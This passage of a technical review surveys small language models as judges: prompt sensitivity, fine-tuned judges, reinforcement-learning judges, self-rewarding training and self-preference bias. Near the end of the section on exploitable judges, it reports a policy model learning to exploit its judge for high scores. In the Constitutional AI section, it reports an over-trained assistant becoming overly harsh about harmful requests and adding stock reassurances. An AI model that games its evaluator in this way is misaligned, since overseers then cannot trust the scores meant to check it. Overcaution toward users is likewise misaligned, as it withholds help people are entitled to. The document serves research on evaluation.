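| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | With reasoning | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 |
| Qwen3-14B | Quick | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | With reasoning | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 |

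The lenient instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by about 10 points when it answered quickly, because it accepted wrong solutions. The strict instruction lowered Phi-4-mini's performance by about 12 points when it reasoned, because it started to reject correct solutions. Qwen3-14B's performance hardly changed under either instruction. Laddha and colleagues conclude that strong judges resist this kind of manipulation.

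The same figures can be read less favourably to Qwen3-14B. A judge that follows an instruction to forgive errors should accept more wrong solutions, and its accuracy will fall because the labels still mark those solutions as wrong. Llama-3.1-8B may have followed the instruction, while Qwen3-14B may have ignored it or sensibly judged that a wrong final answer leaves no room for partial credit. Resistance to added text is welcome when the text is an attack, but a rubric works only if its text can change the judge's verdicts.

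With quick replies, Qwen3-4B improved with all six instructions. It rose from 87.56% to 89.02% with the strict instruction and to 89.71% with the lenient one, and it also improved with the four that told it to emphasise matters such as logic or safety. The strict and lenient instructions can't both have helped by setting the right standard, so the extra text must have helped in some other way that had little to do with its meaning. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B but was much steadier.

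### Do rubrics transfer?

Checklists whose answers a program adds up seem to transfer to small judges. On average, they improved both small and large judges on both of Lee and colleagues' tests. They don't clearly help small judges more than large ones. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, the other two small judges gained an average of 0.03 on each test, while the three largest judges gained 0.05 on SummEval and 0.03 on Topical-Chat. When the judge instead gives its own verdict after reading the checklist, the benefit for small judges is slight in comparisons and uncertain in single scores.

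None of these experiments gave a small judge the same prompt with and without score-level descriptions, so the effect of those descriptions on agreement is unknown. Rubrics for single questions have good results only for judges with at least 32B parameters, and the test of clarified rubrics used only commercial models. In both checklist studies, GPT-4o wrote some or all of the items. A small judge that writes its own checklist may do worse, because it could leave out the same points it would miss when grading.

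## Training a small judge for a format

In most of the experiments so far, researchers only prompted small general-purpose models to act as judges. If a format fails because the model is unfamiliar with it, the format may work after training. For example, Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, failed to print a pair of scores for 77% of the questions when Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023, *JudgeLM*) asked it to score two answers. After they trained it on judgments in that format, it always printed the pair.

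The usual recipe starts with a large model, such as GPT-4, judging many answers in one fixed format. Researchers then fine-tune a small model, which means they adjust its parameters until it reproduces those judgments, and test it on judgments they held back. For one example, training minimises the loss

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th token of the large model's judgment. The loss is low when the small model assigns high probability to every token the large model wrote, whether or not the judgment was right. A good result on held-out judgments therefore shows that the small model can imitate the large one in one format, but not that it judges well.

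### Swapped answers and missing references

Zhu and colleagues trained Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on up to 100,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. In their pairwise format, the model scores both answers first and can then explain the scores. Skipping the explanation cut the time to judge 5,000 pairs on eight graphics cards from 50 minutes to 3.

They made two changes to the training data. They added a copy of each example with the answers and scores swapped, to reduce position bias. They also included a reference answer in some examples and left it out of others, to prepare the judge for prompts with and without one. The table shows results in percent for the 7B judge, trained on only 3,500 examples.

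| Training examples | Test prompt | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | No reference | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| No reference, plus swapped copies | No reference | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| No reference | Reference | 73.1 | 67.8 |
| Always a reference | Reference | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| Always a reference | No reference | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| Sometimes a reference | No reference | 76.9 | 77.1 |
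| Sometimes a reference | Reference | 80.4 | 81.2 |

The judge trained without references became less consistent when it was given one. The judge that always had a reference in training did about as well without one as the judge trained without them. Zhu and colleagues describe a bias in both directions, but in their results it appears mainly in the judge trained without references. Training on a mix of both kinds of example produced a judge that could handle either prompt.

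Writing the explanation before the scores made little difference after training. Agreement was 75.5% instead of 75.9%, and consistency was 74.4% instead of 73.5%.

The changes help the small judge less when it has more training data. The next table compares judges given ordinary training on 100,000 examples with the finished judges, which combine all the changes. Each cell gives agreement with GPT-4, then consistency after a swap.

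| Judge | Ordinary training, no reference | All changes, no reference | All changes, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 83.7, 82.6 | 81.1, 83.6 | 84.1, 84.5 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 85.9, 83.0 | 84.3, 85.0 | 85.5, 87.2 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 90.1, 87.9 | 89.0, 91.4 | 89.3, 92.4 |

Without a reference, the changes added 1.0 point of consistency at 7B, 2.0 at 13B and 3.4 at 33B, and agreement fell slightly at every size. Most of the 7B judge's improvement in consistency came from seeing more examples. Adding a reference to the finished judge's prompt raised agreement by 3.0 points at 7B and 0.3 at 33B. References also helped small untrained judges more than large ones. However, GPT-4 judged the pairs again with references, so the labels differ between the conditions with and without them.

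Agreement with people was lower. PandaLM, an earlier project that trained a 7B judge, has a test set with human labels. On that set, the three JudgeLM judges, from smallest to largest, agreed with people on 65.1%, 69.0% and 75.2% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed on 66.5%.

### Training with rubrics and references

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to score a single answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer. GPT-4 produced 1,000 more rubrics from 50 written by people. It then wrote 20,000 instructions with reference answers, and five answers to each instruction, one for each score. The models learned to write feedback before the score.

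To see which parts mattered, they left out one at a time. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the 7B judge's scores and GPT-4's on two tests. One test comes from GPT-4, like the training data, but has new rubrics. The other, Vicuna Bench, has 80 questions from a different source.

| Training | New rubrics, same source | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.463 | 0.175 |
| Full training | 0.847 | 0.457 |
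| Without the rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference | 0.626 | 0.349 |

The reference mattered most on both tests. Leaving out the rubric removed both the criterion and the descriptions of the score levels, so the experiment can't show whether the descriptions help by themselves. The first column also makes the judge look better than it is. Its labels are the target scores for which GPT-4 wrote the answers, and GPT-4 itself reached only 0.743 when it later scored those answers.

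Kim and colleagues also tested the judges without a reference. The judges scored each answer in a pair separately, repeating at temperature 1 until the two scores differed. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs about helpful, harmless and honest answers, training raised accuracy from 72.9% to 80.1% at 7B and from 73.8% to 79.2% at 13B. Like JudgeLM, Prometheus could judge without the reference it had always been given in training.

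The variety of the training rubrics mattered. A 13B model trained on 12 broad rubrics instead of 1,000 specific ones scored 67.4% on the same pairs, lower than the untrained model.

Training can also improve how a judge uses a reference. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compared Mistral-7B as a judge before and after training. On FLASK, a set of answers that people had scored on 12 qualities, adding a reference raised the untrained model's correlation with the human scores from 0.331 to 0.374. After training, it raised the correlation from 0.425 to 0.545. For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, with about 47 billion parameters, a reference raised the correlation by 0.009 before training and 0.144 after.

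### One judge for two formats

Prometheus 2 also handles both pointwise scoring and pairwise ranking. Kim and colleagues made the pairwise training data by pairing the five answers to each of the original instructions and having GPT-4 write feedback on the differences. They trained one judge for each format and then merged the two. In its simplest form, merging averages the parameters:

θ = αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p

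Here θ_d and θ_p are the parameters of the pointwise and pairwise judges, and α sets the balance between them. The alternative is joint training, in which one model learns from both kinds of example. The table shows the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three pointwise tests and the average percentage agreement with people on three pairwise tests.

| Training | 7B, pointwise | 7B, pairwise | 8x7B, pointwise | 8x7B, pairwise |
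|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1 | 0.541 | 74.6 |
| Pointwise only | 0.539 | 64.8 | 0.625 | 64.4 |
| Pairwise only | – | 72.6 | – | 75.4 |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Pairwise training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 8.5 points and the larger model's by only 0.8, so it corrected a weakness that the larger model barely had. Pointwise training barely improved the 7B model's comparisons and lowered the larger model's accuracy by 10 points.

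Merging clearly improved the 7B judge's scoring, but the merged judge beat the jointly trained one by only 0.4 points on pairwise comparisons and did 5 points worse on HHH Alignment. (Elsewhere the paper gives a lower FLASK correlation for the merged 7B judge, which would lower its pointwise average to about 0.61.) Combining two formats seems to matter, because merging two judges trained on the same format brought no gain on average.

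A newer result favours joint training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to give a reason and then a yes-or-no verdict on one of six criteria. It builds comparisons from the pointwise examples and trains on both together, although the finished judge is given only one answer at a time. This raised the average F1 by 2.5 points over pointwise training alone, to 90.4. The paper argues that joint training should beat merging when the pairs come from the pointwise examples. Prometheus 2 also built its pairs that way, but merging did better there, so reusing the examples can't be the whole explanation. The way the pairs are constructed and the much newer base model may both matter.

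### The cost of specialisation

A trained judge can fail badly when the prompt differs from those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues tested Prometheus-2-7B and ordinary Mistral-7B with the same prompts, which allows a before-and-after comparison. The comparison is rough because they used a later version of Mistral-7B than the one Prometheus 2 started from. The table shows percent accuracy on MT-Bench, with verdicts taken from the token probabilities.

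| Format | Mistral-7B | Prometheus-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring, explanation first | 62.6 | 72.1 |
| Pointwise scoring, no explanation | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| Pairwise scoring, explanation first | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| Pairwise scoring, no explanation | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| Pairwise ranking, explanation first | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| Pairwise ranking, no explanation | 65.5 | 33.4 |

The trained judge is much better at pointwise scoring and slightly better at pairwise ranking with an explanation. It has no clear advantage in pairwise scoring, which wasn't part of its training. It falls to 33.4% in pairwise ranking without an explanation, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

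The likely cause is that Prometheus 2 was trained to write feedback before every verdict, but here it had to give its verdict at once. No experiment tests this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for all the results. Pointwise scoring without an explanation departs from the training in the same way, yet it produced the judge's best result. Confusion alone also can't explain a score so far below 50%.

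Even when the judge wrote an explanation first, its printed choices were only 51.5% accurate. Averaging the probabilities over both answer orders raised accuracy to 75.4%. The judge's training data contained equal numbers of verdicts for the first and second answer, but that evidently didn't remove its position bias under an unfamiliar prompt. Kim and colleagues measured 70.8% accuracy on MT-Bench pairs, excluding ties, when they used the prompt from its training. Anyone using a trained judge should therefore start with its exact original prompt.

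In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tried four trained judges on each other's tests. One was Auto-J, a 13B judge trained on both single answers and pairs. The first two result columns show percent accuracy on pairs, with ties allowed. The last column shows correlation with GPT-4's scores for single answers.

| Judge | Training format | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test |
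|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Pairwise scoring | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.38 |
| PandaLM-7B | Pairwise ranking | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.39 |
| Auto-J-13B | Pointwise and pairwise | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| Prometheus-13B | Pointwise scoring | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | None of these | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.74 |

Prometheus-13B did worst at comparing pairs, but much of that was due to the prompt. When it scored each answer separately and a program compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54.2% and 45.3%. Auto-J, the only one of the four trained on both formats, held up best on the other judges' tests.

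The trained judges also responded poorly to changes in their instructions. When Huang and colleagues prompted JudgeLM-7B to explain before scoring, it still scored first. Adding worked examples to its prompt cut its accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%. Auto-J detected toxic messages about equally well whether the prompt mentioned toxicity (87.4%) or not (87.7%), which suggests that it made little use of the criterion.

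They conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. As a check, they trained DeBERTa, a smaller model that assigns labels and can't write text, on the same kind of data. It scored 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, against 82.4% for a Vicuna model that they trained to write its judgments. The conclusion fits the results, but the cross-tests didn't include the base models before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much flexibility the training destroyed and how much the 2023 models never had.

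### Training on the weighted score

Ordinary fine-tuning treats scores as unrelated labels. Suppose GPT-4 gave an answer a 5. One judge puts a probability of 0.6 on "5" and 0.4 on "4", and another puts 0.6 on "5" and 0.4 on "1". Both get the same loss for the score token, −log 0.6, although the second judge puts the remaining probability on a score much further from 5.

*TRACT* (2025) uses the probability-weighted score in training as well as in testing. The loss on the score is the squared error (Σ_k k · P(k) − y)², where y is the correct score. If the correct score is 5, the two judges' weighted scores of 4.6 and 3.4 give losses of 0.16 and 2.56. The judge also learns to write its reasoning before the score, with the usual loss on the reasoning tokens.

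The small judge first trains on a large model's reasoning. In use, it has to score after its own reasoning, so in the second stage it trains on reasoning that the small model wrote. This addresses a problem with untrained small judges, whose weighted scores became less accurate when they explained before scoring.

Across two base models and four datasets, *TRACT* did better than the other methods trained on the same data. It also beat Prometheus-2-7B, a judge of the same size trained on more data, when both had limited computation per judgment. *TRACT* covers only pointwise scoring and leaves pairwise ranking to later work.

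### Rewarding correct verdicts

A judge can also learn through reinforcement learning. It writes its own reasoning rather than copying someone else's, and gives a verdict. A program then rewards it according to the result. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual reward for a pairwise judge as R = 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

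In the common GRPO family of methods, the judge attempts the same pair several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If correct attempts earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and six of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.75. Before any rescaling, the correct attempts get a signal of +0.25 and the wrong ones −0.75. Training makes every token in a correct attempt more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely.

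*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to both questions with a checkable answer and open-ended ones, by turning them into judging tasks where the right verdict is known. The researchers trained and compared pairwise and pointwise versions of the judge. A labelled pair can in principle be used to train either version, since a program can reward the judge for naming the better answer or for giving it the higher score. The pointwise version can't have position bias because it scores each answer separately, but it may give both the same score.

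According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the trained judges learn to outline criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether a response is correct. In effect, they produce a rubric and a reference as part of their reasoning.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) trains 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on the JudgeLM data with reinforcement learning alone and compares the 7B judge with a fine-tuned version of the same model. The gain in F1 over the fine-tuned version was larger in subjects where more of the tasks need reasoning. The fitted line is 0.2x − 1.05, where x is the percentage of such tasks, which gives a gain of about 3 points when 20% of the tasks need reasoning and 11 points when 60% do. Where little reasoning is needed, fine-tuning works about as well. However, the JudgeLM training labels came from GPT-4, so a "correct" verdict here is one that GPT-4 would give.

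The reward also has a weakness that *Position-Selective Self-Distillation* tries to address. It gives every token in an attempt the same credit, including the tokens where the judge chose the wrong criterion but still reached the right verdict. It also doesn't use any written explanations in the training data of why one answer is better.

### Missing knowledge, new tasks and exploitable judges

None of these objectives reliably supplies facts that the model lacks. A judge that doesn't know which of two dates is right will still guess correctly about half the time, and it earns the same reward for a lucky guess as for knowing the answer. When Huang and colleagues tested judges on spotting false answers to factual questions, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time and GPT-4 72.5%. Training a judge to use references is more practical, if someone can supply them.

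New tasks are also difficult for trained judges. JudgeLM-7B, PandaLM-7B, Auto-J-13B and Prometheus-13B were trained on single exchanges. On two-turn MT-Bench conversations, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. The trained judges that Huang and colleagues tested had learned from ordinary pairs and still often chose polished but wrong answers. They got between 17% and 47% right on each of LLMBar's four sets of misleading pairs, while GPT-4 got between 64% and 77%.

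A judge that does well on held-out data may still fail once another model trains against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges built on Qwen3-8B to provide the reward for training a Llama-3.1-8B model. The Llama model learned to write answers that exploited the judge, and these answers also scored highly on a later version of ArenaHard. This happened with both the pointwise and the pairwise reasoning judge, so changing the format did not prevent it. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as with the pointwise judge.

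## When a small model judges its own answers

A model can also supply its own training signal by judging its own answers. The aim is to improve the model without paying people, or a larger model, to compare answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out a procedure that repeats five steps:

1. Take a prompt, such as a request for a soup recipe.
2. Have the model write several answers, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
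3. Prompt the same model to judge the answers.
4. Keep the best and worst answers as a training pair, or drop the prompt if their scores are equal.
5. Train the model to prefer the best answer to the worst, then start again with the new model.

The last step usually relies on direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ(β log [p(y_w | x) / p₀(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p₀(y_l | x)])

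Here x is the prompt, y_w is the best answer and y_l is the worst. The model in training gives them probabilities p, and a frozen copy from before training gives them probabilities p₀. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the best answer gains probability relative to the worst. The formula doesn't include why an answer won or by how much, so a wrong verdict affects the model as strongly as a right one.

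### Why these answers are hard to judge

Five soup recipes from one model will probably share most of their ingredients and steps, so the model has to judge them on small differences. Errors in the model's knowledge also affect both its answers and its judgments. If it has learned the wrong date for a battle, most of its answers will contain that date, and it may mark down the one correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that model judges agreed much less with experts on questions the judges had themselves answered incorrectly.

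Random mistakes do limited damage. If a judge gets 40% of its pairs wrong at random, the other 60% outweigh them, and the model still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. Systematic mistakes don't average out, so a judge that favours longer answers will reward them in every round, and the model will learn to write them.

The answers from Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model did get longer, from an average length of 1,092 before the first round of self-judging to 1,552 after it and 2,552 after the second. The researchers note that length may account for part of the model's better scores. But they also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, so the extra length doesn't show that the answers got worse.

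### The cost of judging five answers

| Format | Calls for 5 answers | Calls for 60,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 5 | 300,000 |
| Pairwise ranking, one order | 10 | 600,000 |
| Pairwise ranking, both orders | 20 | 1,200,000 |

Pointwise scoring takes the least compute, but its ties are a problem here. If the scores are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, the worst answer is clear, but the program must pick the best at random from the other four. Pairwise ranking counts how many comparisons each answer wins, which usually separates the tied answers. Probability-weighted scores would also break most ties and need only five calls, but Yuan and colleagues instead scored each of four answers three times and averaged the scores, for 12 calls per prompt.

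Comparing each pair of answers in only one order leaves position bias in the results, but this may matter less here than in ordinary judging. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, and the program shows answers in the order the model wrote them, the first answer wins every comparison and the last loses every one. The resulting pair is useless, but it doesn't teach the model a bad habit, because the order of writing has nothing to do with the content. A preference for long answers is more dangerous because the model can learn to write longer ones.

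### High correlation and poor choices

A judge's scores can track quality well across many prompts even when the judge chooses badly among the answers to each one. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the judge scores them 85 and 90. Two answers to a hard prompt have qualities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge scores them 20 and 25. The correlation between scores and quality is 0.97 because the judge gives higher scores to the answers to the easy prompt, but it picks the worse answer both times.

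*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from large Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores in the dataset. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so much of the original correlation came from differences that can't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt.

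To measure the quality of the choices, Landesberg calculates recovery:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Q_judge is the average quality of the answers the judge picks, Q_random is the average for random picks, and Q_best is the average for perfect picks. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages about 0.74. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the gap between random and perfect picks, which in this example would raise the average to about 0.78. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random picks.

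Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and 67% of pairs tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, having it compare answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But pairwise ranking did worse in a smaller test closer to self-judging, in which the judge compared all six pairs of four answers.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, pointwise | Recovery, pairwise | Extra tokens for pairwise |
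|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 140% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 106% |

GPT-5's pointwise recovery here is nearly four times its result in the main test, so the two tests must differ in more than format. These results are a reason to test pairwise ranking before using it, but they come from too few prompts to show that pointwise scoring is better in general.

Scoring each answer repeatedly to break ties also improved accuracy little. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

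In most of these tests, the answers came from different models or different instructions. The test most like self-judging was a pilot with 24 prompts, in which Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four answers and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated at 0.70 with those of GPT-5.2, a stronger judge, yet its recovery was only 2.2%, though 24 prompts are too few for a precise figure. None of the judges is known to have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the only open model among them, Llama-3.3-70B, recovered 18.6% in a separate comparison.

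Self-training can work with a somewhat weaker judge than these figures suggest, because the winner only has to be better than the loser. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set in the main test, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. A mediocre judge could therefore produce useful training pairs when one of the five answers is obviously bad.

### Soft labels and added points

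*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) was an early use of model feedback to train an assistant to be less harmful. The assistant wrote two answers, and a separate model judged which was better under a written principle. This wasn't strictly self-judging, but the format dealt with a problem that self-judging shares: a narrow win and a clear one can produce the same label.

The judge saw the answers as options A and B, and a program read the probability the judge gave each one. These became soft labels for training a preference model, which then supplied the assistant's reward. If the judge gave A a probability of 0.55, the target for A was 0.55, whereas a hard label would have been 1. Bai and colleagues report that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, but give no figures.

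When the model reasoned before judging, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. A probability of 0.98 became 0.6, and one of 0.03 became 0.4. Nearly every label must then have been either 0.4 or 0.6, which kept the direction of the verdict but removed most of its unwarranted confidence. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

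Too much training made the assistant overly harsh about harmful requests or led it to add stock reassurances, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A judge may reasonably reward one such phrase, but the assistant learned to use it almost everywhere.

Soft labels need well-calibrated probabilities. Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter judge was reasonably well calibrated. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the spread of Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities was a poor indicator of how much people disagreed, so a small judge's soft labels might carry less information.

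Yuan and colleagues returned to printed scores but changed how the judge arrived at them. Their prompt tells the judge to add one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expert quality, and to write a short justification before the total. They compared it with an older prompt that describes five levels of quality and has the judge choose one. Before any training as a judge, their 70B model ranked pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt and 26.6% with the older one.

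A result so far below 50% probably means that the older prompt produced many ties, since a tie can't match a human ranking. The comparison came from preliminary experiments with one large model, and the prompts also differ in wording, so it's weak evidence that adding points would help a small judge. Later methods, including those in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), have still kept the additive prompt.

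Training on 1,630 example judgments, which the researchers had checked against human rankings, raised the 70B model's accuracy as a judge from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of training on its own verdicts then raised it to 80.4% and 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from examples that depended on human labels.

### Two small models with and without references

Shi and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on their own verdicts. They first fine-tuned both on about 60,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Each model then wrote five answers per prompt and judged all ten pairs. The researchers used DPO to train each model to prefer the answer with the best average result to the one with the worst.

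In one version, the model judged answers using the better of the two reference-free prompts from Shi and colleagues' judge experiments. In the other, it used the RefEval prompt, with DeepSeek-V3's answers as references. For comparison, they also chose training pairs with ROUGE, a word-overlap formula, and with ArmoRM, an 8B model trained specifically to score answers.

The table shows scores on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, another set of user requests. On both, a judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4's.

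| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuned on DeepSeek-V3's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
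| Then ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Self-judging without references improved both models considerably, so a 7B or 8B model can get a useful signal from judging its own answers. References added another 4.9 to 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and 2.3 to 4.9 on Arena-Hard, though the 2.3-point gain, for Qwen2.5-7B, is within the margin of error. References helped most on coding and mathematics and made less difference to Qwen2.5-7B on creative tasks.

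The small models improved with outside help, and Shi and colleagues call the method "semi-self-improvement". Of Llama-3-8B's 48.1-point gain on AlpacaEval, 28.9 points came from imitating DeepSeek-V3, 13.6 from self-judging and 5.6 from adding references to the judge's prompt. Even the version without references started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-V3's answers.

A repeat of the Llama-3-8B experiment replaced DeepSeek-V3's answers with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. Fine-tuning gave 28.7 on AlpacaEval and 40.7 on Arena-Hard. Self-judging raised these scores to 42.6 and 41.7 without references, and to 44.4 and 58.3 with them. References added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard, more than three times the gain from DeepSeek-V3's references. There is no obvious reason for weaker references to help so much more on one test, and with a single training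 run, the difference could be due to chance.

The final AlpacaEval score was also far lower with reference answers from GPT-4o-mini (44.4) than with those from DeepSeek-V3 (73.1). Most of that gap was already there after fine-tuning. When Qwen2.5-7B only judged other models' answers, weaker references had made it only slightly worse at judging, so a reference's quality seems to matter more when the model also learns to imitate it.

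A version of GPT-4 gave the final scores on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o gave them on Arena-Hard. If those judges and DeepSeek-V3 favour the same style, a model could score higher by adopting it. AlpacaEval corrects for answer length, but not for every such advantage. No humans rated the answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence that references raise the models' scores from large judges than that they improve the answers for people.

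### Preference for one's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. In the training procedure above, the judge writes all five answers, so an equal bonus for each has no effect. The bias matters when some answers are more typical of the model than others. *UDA* (2025) suggests that a judge may favour familiar styles because the judge assigns them higher probability. If so, self-judging would reward the most typical answer and gradually make the model's answers less varied.

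A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) has judges compare their own answers with other models' in both orders, and defines self-preference as choosing their own. A strong model will often do this even if it judges fairly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with trusted judgments of the same answers. It found bias in Llama-3.1-8B and less in larger models, but *UDA* describes stronger self-preference in larger and more capable models. When *UDA* compared models with other judges on ArenaHard, some overrated their own answers by up to 90% and others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

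In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) claim that reference answers reduce a model's bias toward its own answers. Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, then judged all the answers as true or false with a reference in the prompt. The researchers found no significant self-preference. The table shows Cohen's kappa for Mistral-7B's agreement with human verdicts.

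| Who wrote the answers | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B itself | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Mistral-7B judged its own answers about as accurately as other models' answers. But kappa doesn't show whether its mistakes were in its own favour, and the main experiment had no condition without references, so the results fit the claim that references help but can't establish it. Llama-3.1-70B had a kappa of 0.69 on its own TriviaQA answers, compared with 0.87 and 0.93 on the other models'. Only about 12 of its own answers were wrong, so a few verdicts could account for the difference.

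Giving the judge a reference answer probably reduces its bias toward its own answers when a question has one correct answer. On open questions, though, the judge can fail to mark down its own answer for differing from the reference.

Breaking the judgment into objective questions doesn't remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges answered yes-or-no questions that a program could check, such as whether a text followed a formatting instruction. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed answer if it was their own. At 50%, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures would pass 15% of its own. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

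Switching from scores to rankings can even reverse the apparent direction of the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges on medical answers, and each ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by an average of 1.22 places. One GPT judge ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors, yet its measured bias on a rubric scored from 0 to 5 was −0.75, as if it underrated its own answers. Finding no self-preference in one format therefore doesn't show that a judge is unbiased in another.

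*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) proposes replacing pointwise scores with a series of comparisons, each on a single quality such as accuracy and made in both orders. The argument is that a familiar style can raise all of an answer's scores at once, whereas having to pick the more accurate answer makes the judge look at accuracy. This may work for a strong judge but is risky for a small one, because Tripathi and colleagues found that style swayed 3B judges far more in comparisons than in separate scores.

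Changing the answers may be more promising than changing the question. *Beyond the Surface* reports that rewriting different models' answers in one common style reduced self-preference, which fits the idea that judges respond to familiar wording. Hiding the writers' names takes less work and may also help, since *UDA* notes that smaller models favour themselves more when they can see who wrote each answer. Neither step helps when a model makes the same factual error as both writer and judge. Catching that error requires a trusted reference or a different judge.
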